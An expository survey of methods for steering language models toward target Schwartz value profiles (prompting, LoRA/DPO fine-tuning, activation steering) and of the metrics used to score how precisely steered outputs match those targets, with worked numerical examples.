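# Measuring how precisely language models can be steered to target value profiles

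## Value profiles and the three ways of steering a model

Value steering means trying to make a language model's answers express chosen priorities among human values, such as safety, success or care for others, instead of the priorities it shows by default. Researchers write the priorities into the prompt, train the model further, or alter its internal activations while it generates text. Much of this work takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The theory comes with a questionnaire that produces numerical scores, so researchers can measure how precisely the steering worked.

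Suppose someone is choosing between a young company with a fast route to promotion and a public agency with a permanent contract, and wants advice that puts security first and achievement second. A model that recommends the agency has moved in the right direction, but its answer may still be imprecise. It might give promotion no weight at all, or bring in respect for family tradition, which the person didn't ask for. Precision here means how closely the expressed priorities match the requested ones in direction and degree, and whether the values meant to stay unchanged do so. The same request may require a large shift in one model and almost none in another, depending on each model's baseline profile, which is the set of priorities it expresses before any steering.

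### Ten values on a circle

Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that motivate action, apply across situations and are ranked by importance. He traces them to three requirements that every human group faces: biological needs, coordination between people, and the survival and welfare of the group. From these he derives ten basic values. The table lists them in their order around a circle, with goals condensed from Schwartz (2021), *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*.

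| Basic value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through competence, by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
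| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

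The values form a circle, so the last row is next to the first. Values close together on the circle are compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Conformity and tradition share a wedge because they have the same broad goal. Tradition is on the outer edge because it conflicts more strongly with the opposite values. The circle also divides into values that mainly concern a person's own interests (power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction) and the other five, which mainly concern relations with other people.

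People hold opposed values, but Schwartz points out that they pursue them through different acts, at different times and in different settings. This makes it difficult to steer a model towards opposed values, because a short piece of career advice is more like a single act and has little room to express both.

The order of values around the circle also predicts how they relate to outside variables. When a variable is associated with one value, its association with the others usually declines steadily in both directions around the circle. Religiosity, for instance, relates most positively to tradition and least positively to hedonism. Power sits between achievement and security, so the target in the career request, which raises both of those and holds power flat, is somewhat at odds with the theory, though the theory doesn't rule out such a person.

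Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum, so the number of values it is divided into is a matter of convenience. A refined version has 19 values, and several steering studies use it. The choice of version still matters, because the refined one splits security into personal security (safety in one's immediate surroundings) and societal security (stability in the wider society). A request for "security first" could then mean either or both. The job-seeker presumably means personal security, but an experimenter has to specify which meaning is intended.

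### From ratings to a profile

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures how strongly a person holds each value without asking about values in the abstract. Each item describes someone, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, commonly from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One item for hedonism, for example, is "It is important to her to have a good time". The reasoning is that people can recognise their own values in a comparison even if they have never put them into words. The PVQ has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. The longest, the PVQ-RR, has three items for each of the 19 refined values.

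The questionnaire measures values fairly well, but coarsely. Schwartz reports that alpha, a measure of how well the items for one value agree with each other, averages .57 across the ten values in the 21-item version and .77 in the 57-item version. The 57-item version separated all 19 values in 65% of 90 samples of respondents. An experimenter who wants to move a model on one value without moving it on a neighbouring value therefore needs a distinction that the questionnaire does not always detect in people.

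Raw ratings still do not make a value profile, which is a set of scores showing how strongly each value is held relative to the others. Someone who answers 6 to every item has told the researcher nothing about priorities, and neither has someone who answers 2 throughout. The usual remedy is centring, which GESIS, a German social-science institute, recommends for comparing value priorities on the 21-item version:

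c(v) = m(v) − m

Here m(v) is the respondent's average rating on the items for value v, m is their average over all items, and c(v) is the centred score. For example, one person might average 5.3 on security and 4.8 overall, while another averages 5.0 on security and 3.0 overall. The first has the higher raw score for security, but the centred scores are +0.5 and +2.0, because the second person rates security well above other things. Both uniform responders have a centred score of zero on every value.

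The same arithmetic works on a model's answers. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models the 57-item questionnaire, each time in a single conversation. For each value, they averaged the three ratings and subtracted the average of all the ratings in that conversation. Other researchers instead use several methods to score the values expressed in free text.

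Centring matters for any claim about precision because, if every value has the same number of items, the centred scores add up to zero. No intervention can therefore raise one centred score and leave all the others unchanged. Suppose a model's raw rating for security rises by one point and its ratings for the other nine values stay the same. The overall average rises by 0.1, so centred security rises by 0.9 and each of the other nine centred scores falls by 0.1. Centring also removes the respondent's overall level, which some research questions need. The manual for the 57-item version, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), sets out which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

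### What the target can be

The simplest target is a single value to raise or lower. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), for example, trains models to endorse a chosen value less. Such a target doesn't specify how far that value should move or what should happen to the others.

A ranking specifies more. "Security first, achievement second" is a partial ranking because it fixes the top two places and leaves the other eight values unordered. It also doesn't specify how far apart the values are, so security could be barely ahead of achievement or far ahead and still satisfy the request.

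A full vector of scores fills those gaps. The job-seeker's scores, in centred points, might be: security +1.6, achievement +0.9, self-direction +0.2, benevolence +0.2, conformity 0, universalism −0.2, power −0.2, tradition −0.6, hedonism −0.8, stimulation −1.1. Dividing every score by ten would keep the ranking but describe a person with hardly any priorities. In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2024) frame the goal of alignment this way, as a point in a ten-dimensional space whose weights give the relative importance of each basic value. Their labels for individual answers are much coarser, marking each answer as opposing a value (−1), having no clear connection with it (0) or aligning with it (+1).

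A vector determines a ranking, and a ranking determines the top value, but not the reverse. An experiment showing that a model can raise its security score therefore doesn't show that it can rank security and achievement correctly, much less get the distance between them right.

There is a further complication, which is that few questions touch all ten values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, start from full vectors, taken from the PVQ answers of 152 people, and cut them down for each question. A language model first labels how relevant each value is to the question. The system then computes

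s(v) = u(v) · r(v)

where u(v) is the person's centred score and r(v) is the relevance label, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The two values with the highest products become the targets. If the choice between two jobs fully engages security, achievement and stimulation, the job-seeker's products are +1.6, +0.9 and −1.1, and security and achievement win. What goes into the model at that point is a pair of value names. The profile has done its work in choosing them, and the distance between +1.6 and +0.9 has dropped out.

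### Prompting

A prompt can name a value, define it or describe a person who holds it. Prompting changes nothing inside the model, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) compares a neutral baseline prompt with one explicitly conditioned on Schwartz's values. Rozen and colleagues describe the value instead of naming it. Their "Value Anchor" prompt adds the instruction "Answer as a person that is [value]" and fills the slot with a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws". They took the phrases from a different value questionnaire than the one the model would answer, so that the prompt would not give the model the items it was about to rate.

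Poole and Jahanbakhsh give the model the two target values with short definitions, tell it that the person strongly values them, and list up to two relevant values that the person cares about less than average. They also instruct the model not to mention the value names in its answer. For comparison, they write prompts from the whole profile, sorting the values into five bands that run from "strongly prioritize" (a centred score above 1.0) to "much lower priority" (−1.0 or below). The job-seeker's security falls in the top band and achievement in the next. A security score of 1.1 would produce the same words as one of 2.5. A prompt could use finer wording than five bands, but someone would have to choose it, and there is no standard way to translate PVQ scores into words.

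### Fine-tuning with LoRA and DPO

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples and so changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Changing all of them is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition beside them. As *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, sets out the standard form, a layer's output becomes

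y = Wx + BAx

where x is the input to the layer, W is the frozen weight matrix with k rows and d columns, A is a trainable matrix with r rows and d columns, and B is a trainable matrix with k rows and r columns. The rank r is far smaller than k or d. For a square matrix of 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, the addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers against nearly 16.8 million in W. B usually starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. The trained pair of matrices, called an adapter, can stay separate, and this suits value steering because a researcher can keep one adapter per value and load whichever the target calls for.

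Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one way of deciding how to change the numbers that LoRA makes trainable. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the original model, which helps keep the trained model close to the original.

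What an adapter learns depends on its preference pairs, and two studies that both train one adapter per value build these pairs differently. Poole and Jahanbakhsh draw roughly 137 pairs per value from written dilemmas, each of which sets two values from different higher-order groups against each other. The chosen answer strongly expresses the target value and the rejected one does not. Because the rejected answer usually expresses a competing value, the adapter for security, for example, also learns to reject answers that favor those competing values. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* builds its pairs from survey statements. It reverses the preferred order only for the value to be lowered and keeps the original order for every other value, to discourage unintended shifts. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's pairs do not directly represent this goal of leaving other values unchanged.

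### Activation steering

Activation steering leaves both the weights and the prompt as they are and intervenes while the model runs. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and between layers each token (a word or part of a word) has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the layers read and add to. The intervention adds a fixed list of numbers to it:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position, and v is the steering vector, which has as many entries as h. The number α sets the steering strength, and h' is the altered state that the later layers receive. A positive α steers the model towards the value, a negative α steers it away, and α = 0 leaves it unchanged.

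The vector comes from contrasting texts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, for example one about love and one about hate, and subtracted the hidden state of the second from that of the first. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the difference over many pairs:

v = (1/N) · Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

N is the number of pairs, the sum runs over all of them, xᵢ⁺ is the text in pair i that expresses the value, and xᵢ⁻ is the one that does not. If one pair concerns a mortgage and another a job offer, averaging should cancel out those topics and keep what the positive texts share. It will also keep anything else they share. For example, if every security text were also more cautious in tone than its partner, the vector would include caution.

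Researchers must also choose where to read the states and where to add the vector. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reads the states at the last token of each contrasting text, while the main tests in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) read the states and add the vector at the position just before the answer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh extract the direction with principal component analysis, which finds the main axis along which the differences vary, instead of taking a plain average. They then add the vectors for the two target values across a band of middle-to-late layers.

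This intervention seems the easiest of the three to adjust by degrees, because its strength is a number, α. But α measures a displacement inside the model, and a given increase in it does not correspond to a fixed number of points on the PVQ. The effect of α also depends on the length of v, so a strength of 1 in one study may not equal a strength of 1 in another. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose a strength of 1 through a search that gave equal weight to the logical quality of the answers and to the gain in target values over opposed ones. They used that strength for everyone, whether a person's score for the target value was slightly or far above average.

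## How the distance between a target and an output is scored

After steering a model, an experimenter needs to measure the distance between the requested profile and the one the model expressed. There are several ways to compute this distance, and the choice can change which of two outputs counts as closer to the target.

For example, the target ratings for four of the job-seeker's values, on the PVQ's six-point scale, might be security 5, achievement 4, benevolence 3 and stimulation 2, or (5, 4, 3, 2). One steering method produces output A, rated (3.5, 3.3, 3.1, 2.9), and another produces output B, rated (4, 5, 3, 2). Output A has the four values in the right order but rates them almost equally. Output B matches the targets for benevolence and stimulation exactly but puts achievement above security.

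### Five ways to score the same two outputs

Rank correlation compares only the order of the values. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and, when there are no ties, computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a value's rank in the target and its rank in the output, and n is the number of values. For A every d is 0, so ρ is 1. B swaps the top two, which makes d² equal to 1 for two values, and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The spacing between scores never enters the formula, so (6, 3, 2, 1) would also get a perfect 1. Nor does it matter where in the ranking a swap happens. If B had swapped benevolence and stimulation instead, ρ would still be 0.8, though the job-seeker presumably cares more about the top of the list. The cost of a mistake also depends on the number of values: in a ranking of ten, swapping the top two lowers ρ only to 0.99.

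Top-k overlap is the share of the target's k highest values that are also among the output's k highest. With k = 1, A scores 1 and B scores 0. With k = 2, both score 1 because the order within the top two doesn't count. A larger k also makes a high score more likely by chance, since a random ordering of four values has an expected overlap of 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.75 for k = 3.

Error measures compare the scores directly. The mean absolute error is the average distance between target and output across the values. A's distances are 1.5, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, which average 0.8. B's are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Mean squared error squares each distance before averaging, so one large miss counts more than several small ones. An output that missed security by two points and got everything else right would tie with B on absolute error, but its mean squared error would be 1.0, compared with 0.5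 for B. Neither measure accounts for the order of the values.

Jensen-Shannon divergence treats a profile as a set of shares that add up to 1. Dividing the target by its sum, 14, gives security a share of 0.36 and stimulation 0.14. If P and Q are the shares in the target and the output, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m)

where p, q and m are the shares of one value in P, Q and M, and each sum runs over all the values. The result is 0 for identical shares and at most 1. It comes to 0.012 for A and 0.006 for B. Because only shares count, (2.5, 2, 1.5, 1) would match the target perfectly at half its strength. Centred scores can be negative, so they need some conversion before they can serve as shares, and the choice of conversion affects the answer. The numbers also tend to look small. On a scale that starts at 1, no value can have a share of zero, and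 even the opposite profiles (6, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 6) are only 0.32 apart.

The last family subtracts the average of the other values from the target value. If security is the target, A scores 3.5 − 3.1 = 0.4 and B scores 4 − 3.33 = 0.67. B scores higher even though security is not its highest value. An exact match to the request would score 2, while (6, 1, 1, 1) would score 5, so the closest match does not get the highest score.

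| Score | Output A | Output B | Exact match | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | How far apart the values are |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 | 1 | Everything below first place |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | Order within the top two, and everything below |
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | Order |
| Mean squared error | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0 | Order |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0 | Overall level |
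| Security minus the rest | 0.4 | 0.67 | 2.0 | The requested amount, and differences among the rest |

A is more precise by rank correlation and top-1 overlap, the two tie on top-2 overlap, and B is more precise by every other measure. Which measure to use depends on what the profile is for. If the model has to choose between the agency and the start-up, B will probably recommend the wrong job despite its small average error. A is a poor guide to how much salary the job-seeker should give up for a permanent contract, because it treats the four values as almost equally important.

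A coarser kind of score, such as the control success rate, leaves out the profile and measures the share of answers that a judge model classifies as prioritising the target value. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which studies conflicts between pairs of values, measures ranking and orientation, and notes that magnitudes would still need calibrating before anyone could compare competing priorities quantitatively. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report rank correlation, divergence and top-k overlap side by side, because rank correlation doesn't capture magnitude. In their main comparison of eight conditions, rank correlation and divergence gave the same order from best to worst. Disagreements like the one between A and B may therefore matter less in averages over thousands of answers than in single cases, though one comparison can't establish that.

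### Perspective controllability

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) introduced the practice of scoring value steering by subtracting the score for the other values from the score for the target values, in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They used it to compare how readily different models adopt a set of values when prompted to, which they called perspective controllability.

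They sorted the ten basic values into the four higher-order groups, with hedonism under openness to change. For each group they told the model that it was a person "attributing extremely more importance" to the values in that group. They then put the PVQ items to the model one at a time, so that it never saw its earlier answers, and repeated the whole questionnaire 50 times with the answer options in different orders, since models can favour an option for its position. They rescaled the value scores to run from 0 to 1 and computed

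C(P) = mean score of the values in P − mean score of the values outside P

where P is the requested group. The model's overall score is the average of C(P) over the four groups. If a request for self-enhancement brings power to 0.9 and achievement to 0.8 while the other eight values average 0.3, then C(P) is 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.55.

A model can score well on a single group without responding to the prompt. For example, a model with a benevolent default profile would have a positive C(P) for self-transcendence even if the prompt had no effect on it. But the same default would make C(P) negative for some of the other groups, and the differences roughly cancel over all four, so an unresponsive model's average is near zero.

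Of the 16 models, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had the highest PVQ score, 0.681, when the request was in the system message and addressed the model as "you". That is a gap of about 3.4 points on the six-point scale. The June version scored 0.680, and several older or smaller models scored close to zero. GPT-4 scored only 0.518, but it may not be worse at the task. The prompt specified "extremely more importance" without giving an amount, and the score keeps rising until the requested values are at the top of the scale and all the others are at the bottom. A lower score could therefore mean either that GPT-4 responded less to the request or that it portrayed a more believable person.

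The score also doesn't show whether the gap comes from raising the requested values or lowering the others. Raising the requested values from 0.5 to 0.9 while the rest stay at 0.5 gives a score of 0.4, and so does leaving the requested values at 0.5 and lowering the rest to 0.1. Someone who wanted more weight on security without losing interest in other people would consider only the first a success.

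Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, reused the score to pick a model and a prompt for a simulation in which agents with assigned values talk and then rate how much they trust each other. They gave the 40-item PVQ to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, again with 50 repetitions. They requested both single basic values and higher-order groups. They also varied four features of the request: whether it was in the system prompt or the user prompt, whether it used "you" or described a third person, whether it defined the value, and whether the experiment was in English or Japanese.

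Gemini had the highest scores in both languages. Its best scores for single values were 0.82 in English and 0.70 in Japanese, both with a definition in a second-person system prompt. Small changes in wording could have a large effect on the score. In Japanese, without a definition, switching Gemini's system prompt from the second person to the third cut its score for single values from 0.62 to 0.34. The effects differed between models, and GPT-4o generally did better with the third person.

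Two of the comparisons are less reliable than the averages suggest. The experimenters abandoned any combination of model and prompt in which at least 10% of the items got no valid answer in the first round, which left many gaps, especially for Claude and in Japanese. GPT-4o's average for single values is 0.63 in English, across eight prompts, and 0.49 in Japanese, across only three. On the three prompts scored in both languages, the English average is 0.60, which reduces the difference between the languages from 0.14 to 0.11.

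In the other comparison, between single values and groups, Sakamoto and colleagues found single values consistently harder to control. They suggest that models may grasp broad concepts more easily, but part of the difference could come from the formula. Suppose a model has power and achievement both at 0.9 and the other eight values at 0.2. This profile scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 if the request was for self-enhancement, but only 0.62 if it was for power alone, because achievement then counts as one of the values that weren't requested. Schwartz's theory predicts that adjacent values will tend to rise together, so a score for a single value will usually include this penalty. The gap in Gemini's English averages, 0.77 for single values and 0.86 for groups, is about the same size as the penalty in this example.

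### Measuring from a starting point

Perspective controllability does not account for the baseline profile, so a high score for one request may reflect the model's defaults as much as the steering. One remedy is to report the change from the unsteered model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) puts each model's own stated ranking of 16 values into the system prompt and measures the resulting change in Spearman's ρ between that ranking and the model's choices. A few models improved modestly, but many got worse, and the Claude models did so consistently. The final correlations alone would not have shown this, because a model that fell from 0.7 to 0.6 would still look fairly well aligned with the ranking.

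*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) instead measures the distance between the highest and lowest average scores a trait reaches as the steering strength goes from −1 to +1. This shows how far the method can push a trait, but not whether it can set the trait to a chosen level within that range.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, combine a starting point with a target amount, and they divide the resulting error into two parts. Write b for the baseline, t for the target and o for the output, each a list of scores. The steering error is the straight-line distance between target and output:

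steering error = ‖t − o‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The requested movement is t − b. The remaining error, t − o, has one part that runs along the line of the request and another at right angles to it. To find the parallel part, compute

q = (t − o)·(t − b) / ‖t − b‖²

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Then

miscalibration = |q|

orthogonality = ‖(t − o) − q(t − b)‖ / ‖o − b‖

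Miscalibration is how far the output overshoots or undershoots the target along the requested direction, as a fraction of the movement requested. Orthogonality is the movement perpendicular to that direction, as a fraction of the total movement that took place.

Suppose there are only two values, security and tradition, with the baseline at (0, 0). The request is to raise security by 2 and leave tradition alone, so the target is (2, 0). The model produces (1, 1). The error t − o is (1, −1), and its length, √2 or about 1.41, is the steering error. The model moved 1 of the requested 2 toward the target, so miscalibration is 0.5. It also moved 1 sideways, and dividing that by its total movement of √2 gives an orthogonality of 0.71.

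An output of (3, 0) would also have a miscalibration of 0.5, because it goes too far. The absolute value hides whether an output overshoots or undershoots, but the sign of q would show it (positive for too little, negative for too much). Orthogonality alone doesn't show how much tradition changed, because its denominator is the distance travelled. The same rise of 1 in tradition gives 0.71 when security reaches 1 and 0.32 when security reaches 3.

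The different denominators also mean that miscalibration and orthogonality can both improve while the steering error gets worse, so anyone using the decomposition needs all three numbers. For example, moving from (1, 1) to (2.5, 1.5) lowers miscalibration from 0.5 to 0.25 and orthogonality from 0.71 to 0.51, but raises the steering error from 1.41 to 1.58.

### What the decomposition found in rewritten text

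Chang and colleagues tested how models rewrite texts, not which values they express. They measured four properties of the rewritten texts: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They chose properties they could score with fixed rules, such as a formula based on word and sentence length, so that errors would reflect the model being tested rather than the scoring method.

Their main test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each, for 2,048 requests in all. Each property ran from 0 to 1. Every goal changed three properties and left the fourth as it was, and the prompt described the size of each change in words, with "slightly" for less than 0.2 and "much" for more than 0.5. The experimenters sorted targets and outputs into the same bands before scoring them, to avoid penalising a model for the prompt's vagueness. They also spread the goals evenly over the possible combinations,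 whereas a collection of real requests would include many for a more formal and longer text and very few for a more formal and shorter one.

For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models came closer to moving the right amount, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 for the version with 70 billion. Orthogonality hardly improved, and the lowest median in the Llama family was 0.718, almost the same as for the (1, 1) output above, which moved as far sideways as towards the target.

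Much of the sideways movement followed associations between the properties. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 tended to make it more formal too. Its median steering error was 0.404 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions. If values behave the same way, which the rewriting experiment can't confirm, the job-seeker's profile is difficult because it asks for more achievement without more power.

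More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left orthogonality high. Producing several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached a median steering error of 0.404, lower than any model reached in one attempt. After that, each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031.

The experimenters then trained the small Llama by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for low steering error. The test was easier, with two properties and only one to change, so its figures are not comparable with those above. The table gives the averages, including those for two versions of the training that rewarded reducing only one part of the error.

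| Training reward | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The original model's orthogonality score is excellent partly because it copied the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, and an unchanged text has no side effects. Its miscalibration, close to 1, shows that it delivered little of the requested change. Training on orthogonality alone produced the lowest orthogonality and the highest steering error in the table. A method for steering values can likewise score well on side effects by changing almost nothing.

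These formulas are harder to apply to value profiles than to the rewriting test. There is no fixed rule for scoring the benevolence in an answer, so the scores have to come from questionnaires or judge models, whose mistakes become part of the measured steering error. The baseline is also less stable than a source text. Kovač and colleagues found that talking to GPT-3.5 about chess, grammar or jokes before giving it the PVQ significantly changed its scores on all ten values, although the conversations weren't meant to affect them. A baseline measured in one context may therefore be wrong for an output produced in another.

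Centring can produce nonzero error scores through arithmetic alone. Centred scores add up to zero, so a rise of 1 in the raw security rating alone becomes +0.9 for security and −0.1 for each of the other nine values. If the target is "centred security up by 1, everything else unchanged", which is unreachable because the changes must also add up to zero, that rise has a miscalibration of 0.1 and an orthogonality of 0.32, even though only the raw security rating changed. Both figures are zero if the target is written as +0.9 for security and −0.1 for each of the others.

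## Success rates when one value is targeted

Researchers who target a single value can measure success with the control success rate (CSR), the share of answers that a judge classifies as prioritising that value. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) used CSR to test ConVA, their form of activation steering, in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*.

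### How ConVA steers towards one value

Jin and colleagues encountered the problem of unrelated features getting into a steering vector when they simply asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences promoting security and 100 resisting it. Of the 25 most frequent content words in each set, only three appeared in both. Words like "online", "digital" and "financial" were common in the positive texts and rare in the negative ones, so a vector made from these texts would partly represent computing and money.

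They therefore built the texts in matched pairs. GPT-4o wrote 25 positive texts in each of four formats (first or third person, statement or question), then wrote an opposite for each one, keeping the grammar and situation as close as possible. The opposite also had to present the character's behaviour as justified, so that the negative texts wouldn't simply be disapproving. This gave 100 pairs per value. For the value "security", the number of shared frequent words rose from three to 17. Three people checked a sample of 200 texts across all the values and found 95% to 99% of them suitable.

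ConVA then trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a hidden state h and estimates the probability that the text expresses the value:

P(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The steering vector v is w scaled to a length of 1.

Instead of adding a fixed amount of v, ConVA calculates the smallest shift ε that brings the probe's estimate up to a threshold P₀:

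ε = (ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w·h − b) / ‖w‖

For security on Llama-2-7b-chat, the main test model, P₀ was 0.975, which makes the first term 3.66. Suppose ‖w‖ is 2. A token with a probability of 0.30 has w·h + b = −0.85, so its shift is (3.66 + 0.85)/2, or about 2.3. A token at 0.90 is shifted by about 0.7, and one at 0.98 is not shifted. The method thus adjusts the shift to each token's starting probability. But P₀ is a level of confidence that the value is present, not a measure of how strong the value is, and a text can very clearly express a mild preference for security.

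ConVA applies the shift at every token position, in each layer where the probe classifies new texts with more than 90% accuracy. It skips the last five layers, because changes there tended to make the output less fluent.

The remaining part of ConVA is a gate, which uses a separate classifier to score how strongly the user's question relates to the target value. ConVA intervenes only when the score exceeds a second threshold. When the target value is security, the gate should open for the job-seeker's question but not for a question about the orbit of Mars.

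### How often it worked

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 100 open questions, each offering a choice between an action that serves the value and one that doesn't. In one question for hedonism, Sarah can spend her bonus on a luxurious vacation or save it for her child's education. GPT-4o then labelled each answer "Yes" if it leaned towards the action that serves the value and "No" if it didn't.

On Llama-2-7b-chat, Jin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 29.6% across the ten values, with at least 97% of answers fluent for every value. A relative improvement of 30% could be a rise from 0.60 to 0.78 or from 0.30 to 0.39. The average improvement was 98.5% for Vicuna 13B and 40.8% for Mistral 7B, and the paper lists five figures, from 13.8% to 41.2%, for six models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. These figures can't be used to rank the models by how well ConVA worked on them,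 because a large relative gain is easier to get when the rival method is weak.

Three people also labelled a sample of Llama-2-7b-chat's answers, ten per value for each method. The table compares ConVA with contrastive activation addition, the averaging method described earlier, and with a prompt that defines the value and assigns the model "a high level" of it.

| Method | CSR from each labeller | Share of answers rated fluent |
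|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.30, 0.40, 0.43 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.49, 0.52, 0.47 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| ConVA | 0.79, 0.87, 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

The labellers' majority verdict matched GPT-4o's on 94% of the answers, so GPT-4o seems a reasonable judge of this yes-or-no question. But GPT-4o also wrote the training texts and the test questions, so the experiment largely tests GPT-4o's version of each value. Jin and colleagues checked the questions by hand, which guards against obvious errors but not a narrow range of situations.

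The low rates for prompting may reflect Llama-2-7b-chat's caution as much as its priorities. When asked whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of modern ones, the unsteered model listed pros and cons. The prompted model praised heritage but recommended a balance, while ConVA's answer supported only tradition. If the judge counts a balanced answer as a failure, part of the gap between prompting (0.30–0.43) and ConVA (0.79–0.87) comes from how readily each method gets the model to take sides. A prompt that demanded a recommendation might have narrowed the gap.

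When the model was prompted to play someone who violates the target value, ConVA's shift had about as high a success rate as it did without that prompt. Combining the shift with a prompt in favour of the value improved the result slightly.

The test of the shift's effect on the model's other abilities used four subjects (jurisprudence, global facts, astronomy and business ethics) from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The unmodified model scored 0.476. With the shift always on, it scored 0.272, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing, and with the gate it scored 0.455. The gate protects exam answers mainly by keeping the shift off, so the 0.455 doesn't show that the shift is harmless. When the job-seeker asks about the two jobs, the gate opens, and any facts in the answer about pensions or notice periods come from the altered model. The fluency rating wouldn't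 catch a factual mistake there, because its prompt covers only grammar.

It is also unclear which part of ConVA makes it work. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes, which classified value expression very well but made worse steering vectors than plain averages did. At the same steering weight, vectors taken from unprompted answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire scores by 2.41 points when built from averages and by 1.72 when built from probe weights. Jin and colleagues found the opposite order when they compared whole methods. ConVA's advantage may therefore come from adjusting the shift for each token and spreading it over many layers. Its matched texts also helped, since ConVA did worse without them.

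### What a success rate leaves out

A CSR of 0.83 means that 83% of the answers favoured the value. It doesn't measure how strongly they favoured it. "Take the agency job, though the start-up's promotion prospects deserve some weight" and "never give up a permanent contract" would both earn a "Yes" for security. The job-seeker asked for security at +1.6 in centred points, but a method that always produced +3 could still have a perfect success rate.

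The success rate also leaves out the rest of the profile. The judge considers only one value per question, so it would give the same label to two answers that recommend the agency, even if one also lectures the job-seeker about family duty. Steering toward the target value could well shift other values too. Jin and colleagues found that the vectors for security and self-direction pointed in similar directions in one of Llama-2-7b-chat's middle layers, although Schwartz's theory places the two values in opposed groups.

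High baselines also limit how much improvement a method can show. If a model already puts benevolence first in 90 of 100 answers, no method can achieve a relative improvement of more than about 11%. Han and colleagues found that higher starting scores went with smaller gains on questionnaires across several models, with correlations of −0.66 and −0.74 for the two kinds of vector they tested. Some of that correlation arises because the gain is the final score minus the starting score. Even so, a small gain on benevolence is weak evidence that benevolence is hard to steer.

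For similar reasons, success rates from different papers can't be compared directly. Jin and colleagues ask GPT-4o whether an answer prioritises the value. Han and colleagues, in their test on dilemmas, ask GPT-4o-mini whether the steered or unsteered answer expresses the value more strongly, and allow ties. When they repeated the test with three other judge models, the four judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), but the overall trends stayed the same.

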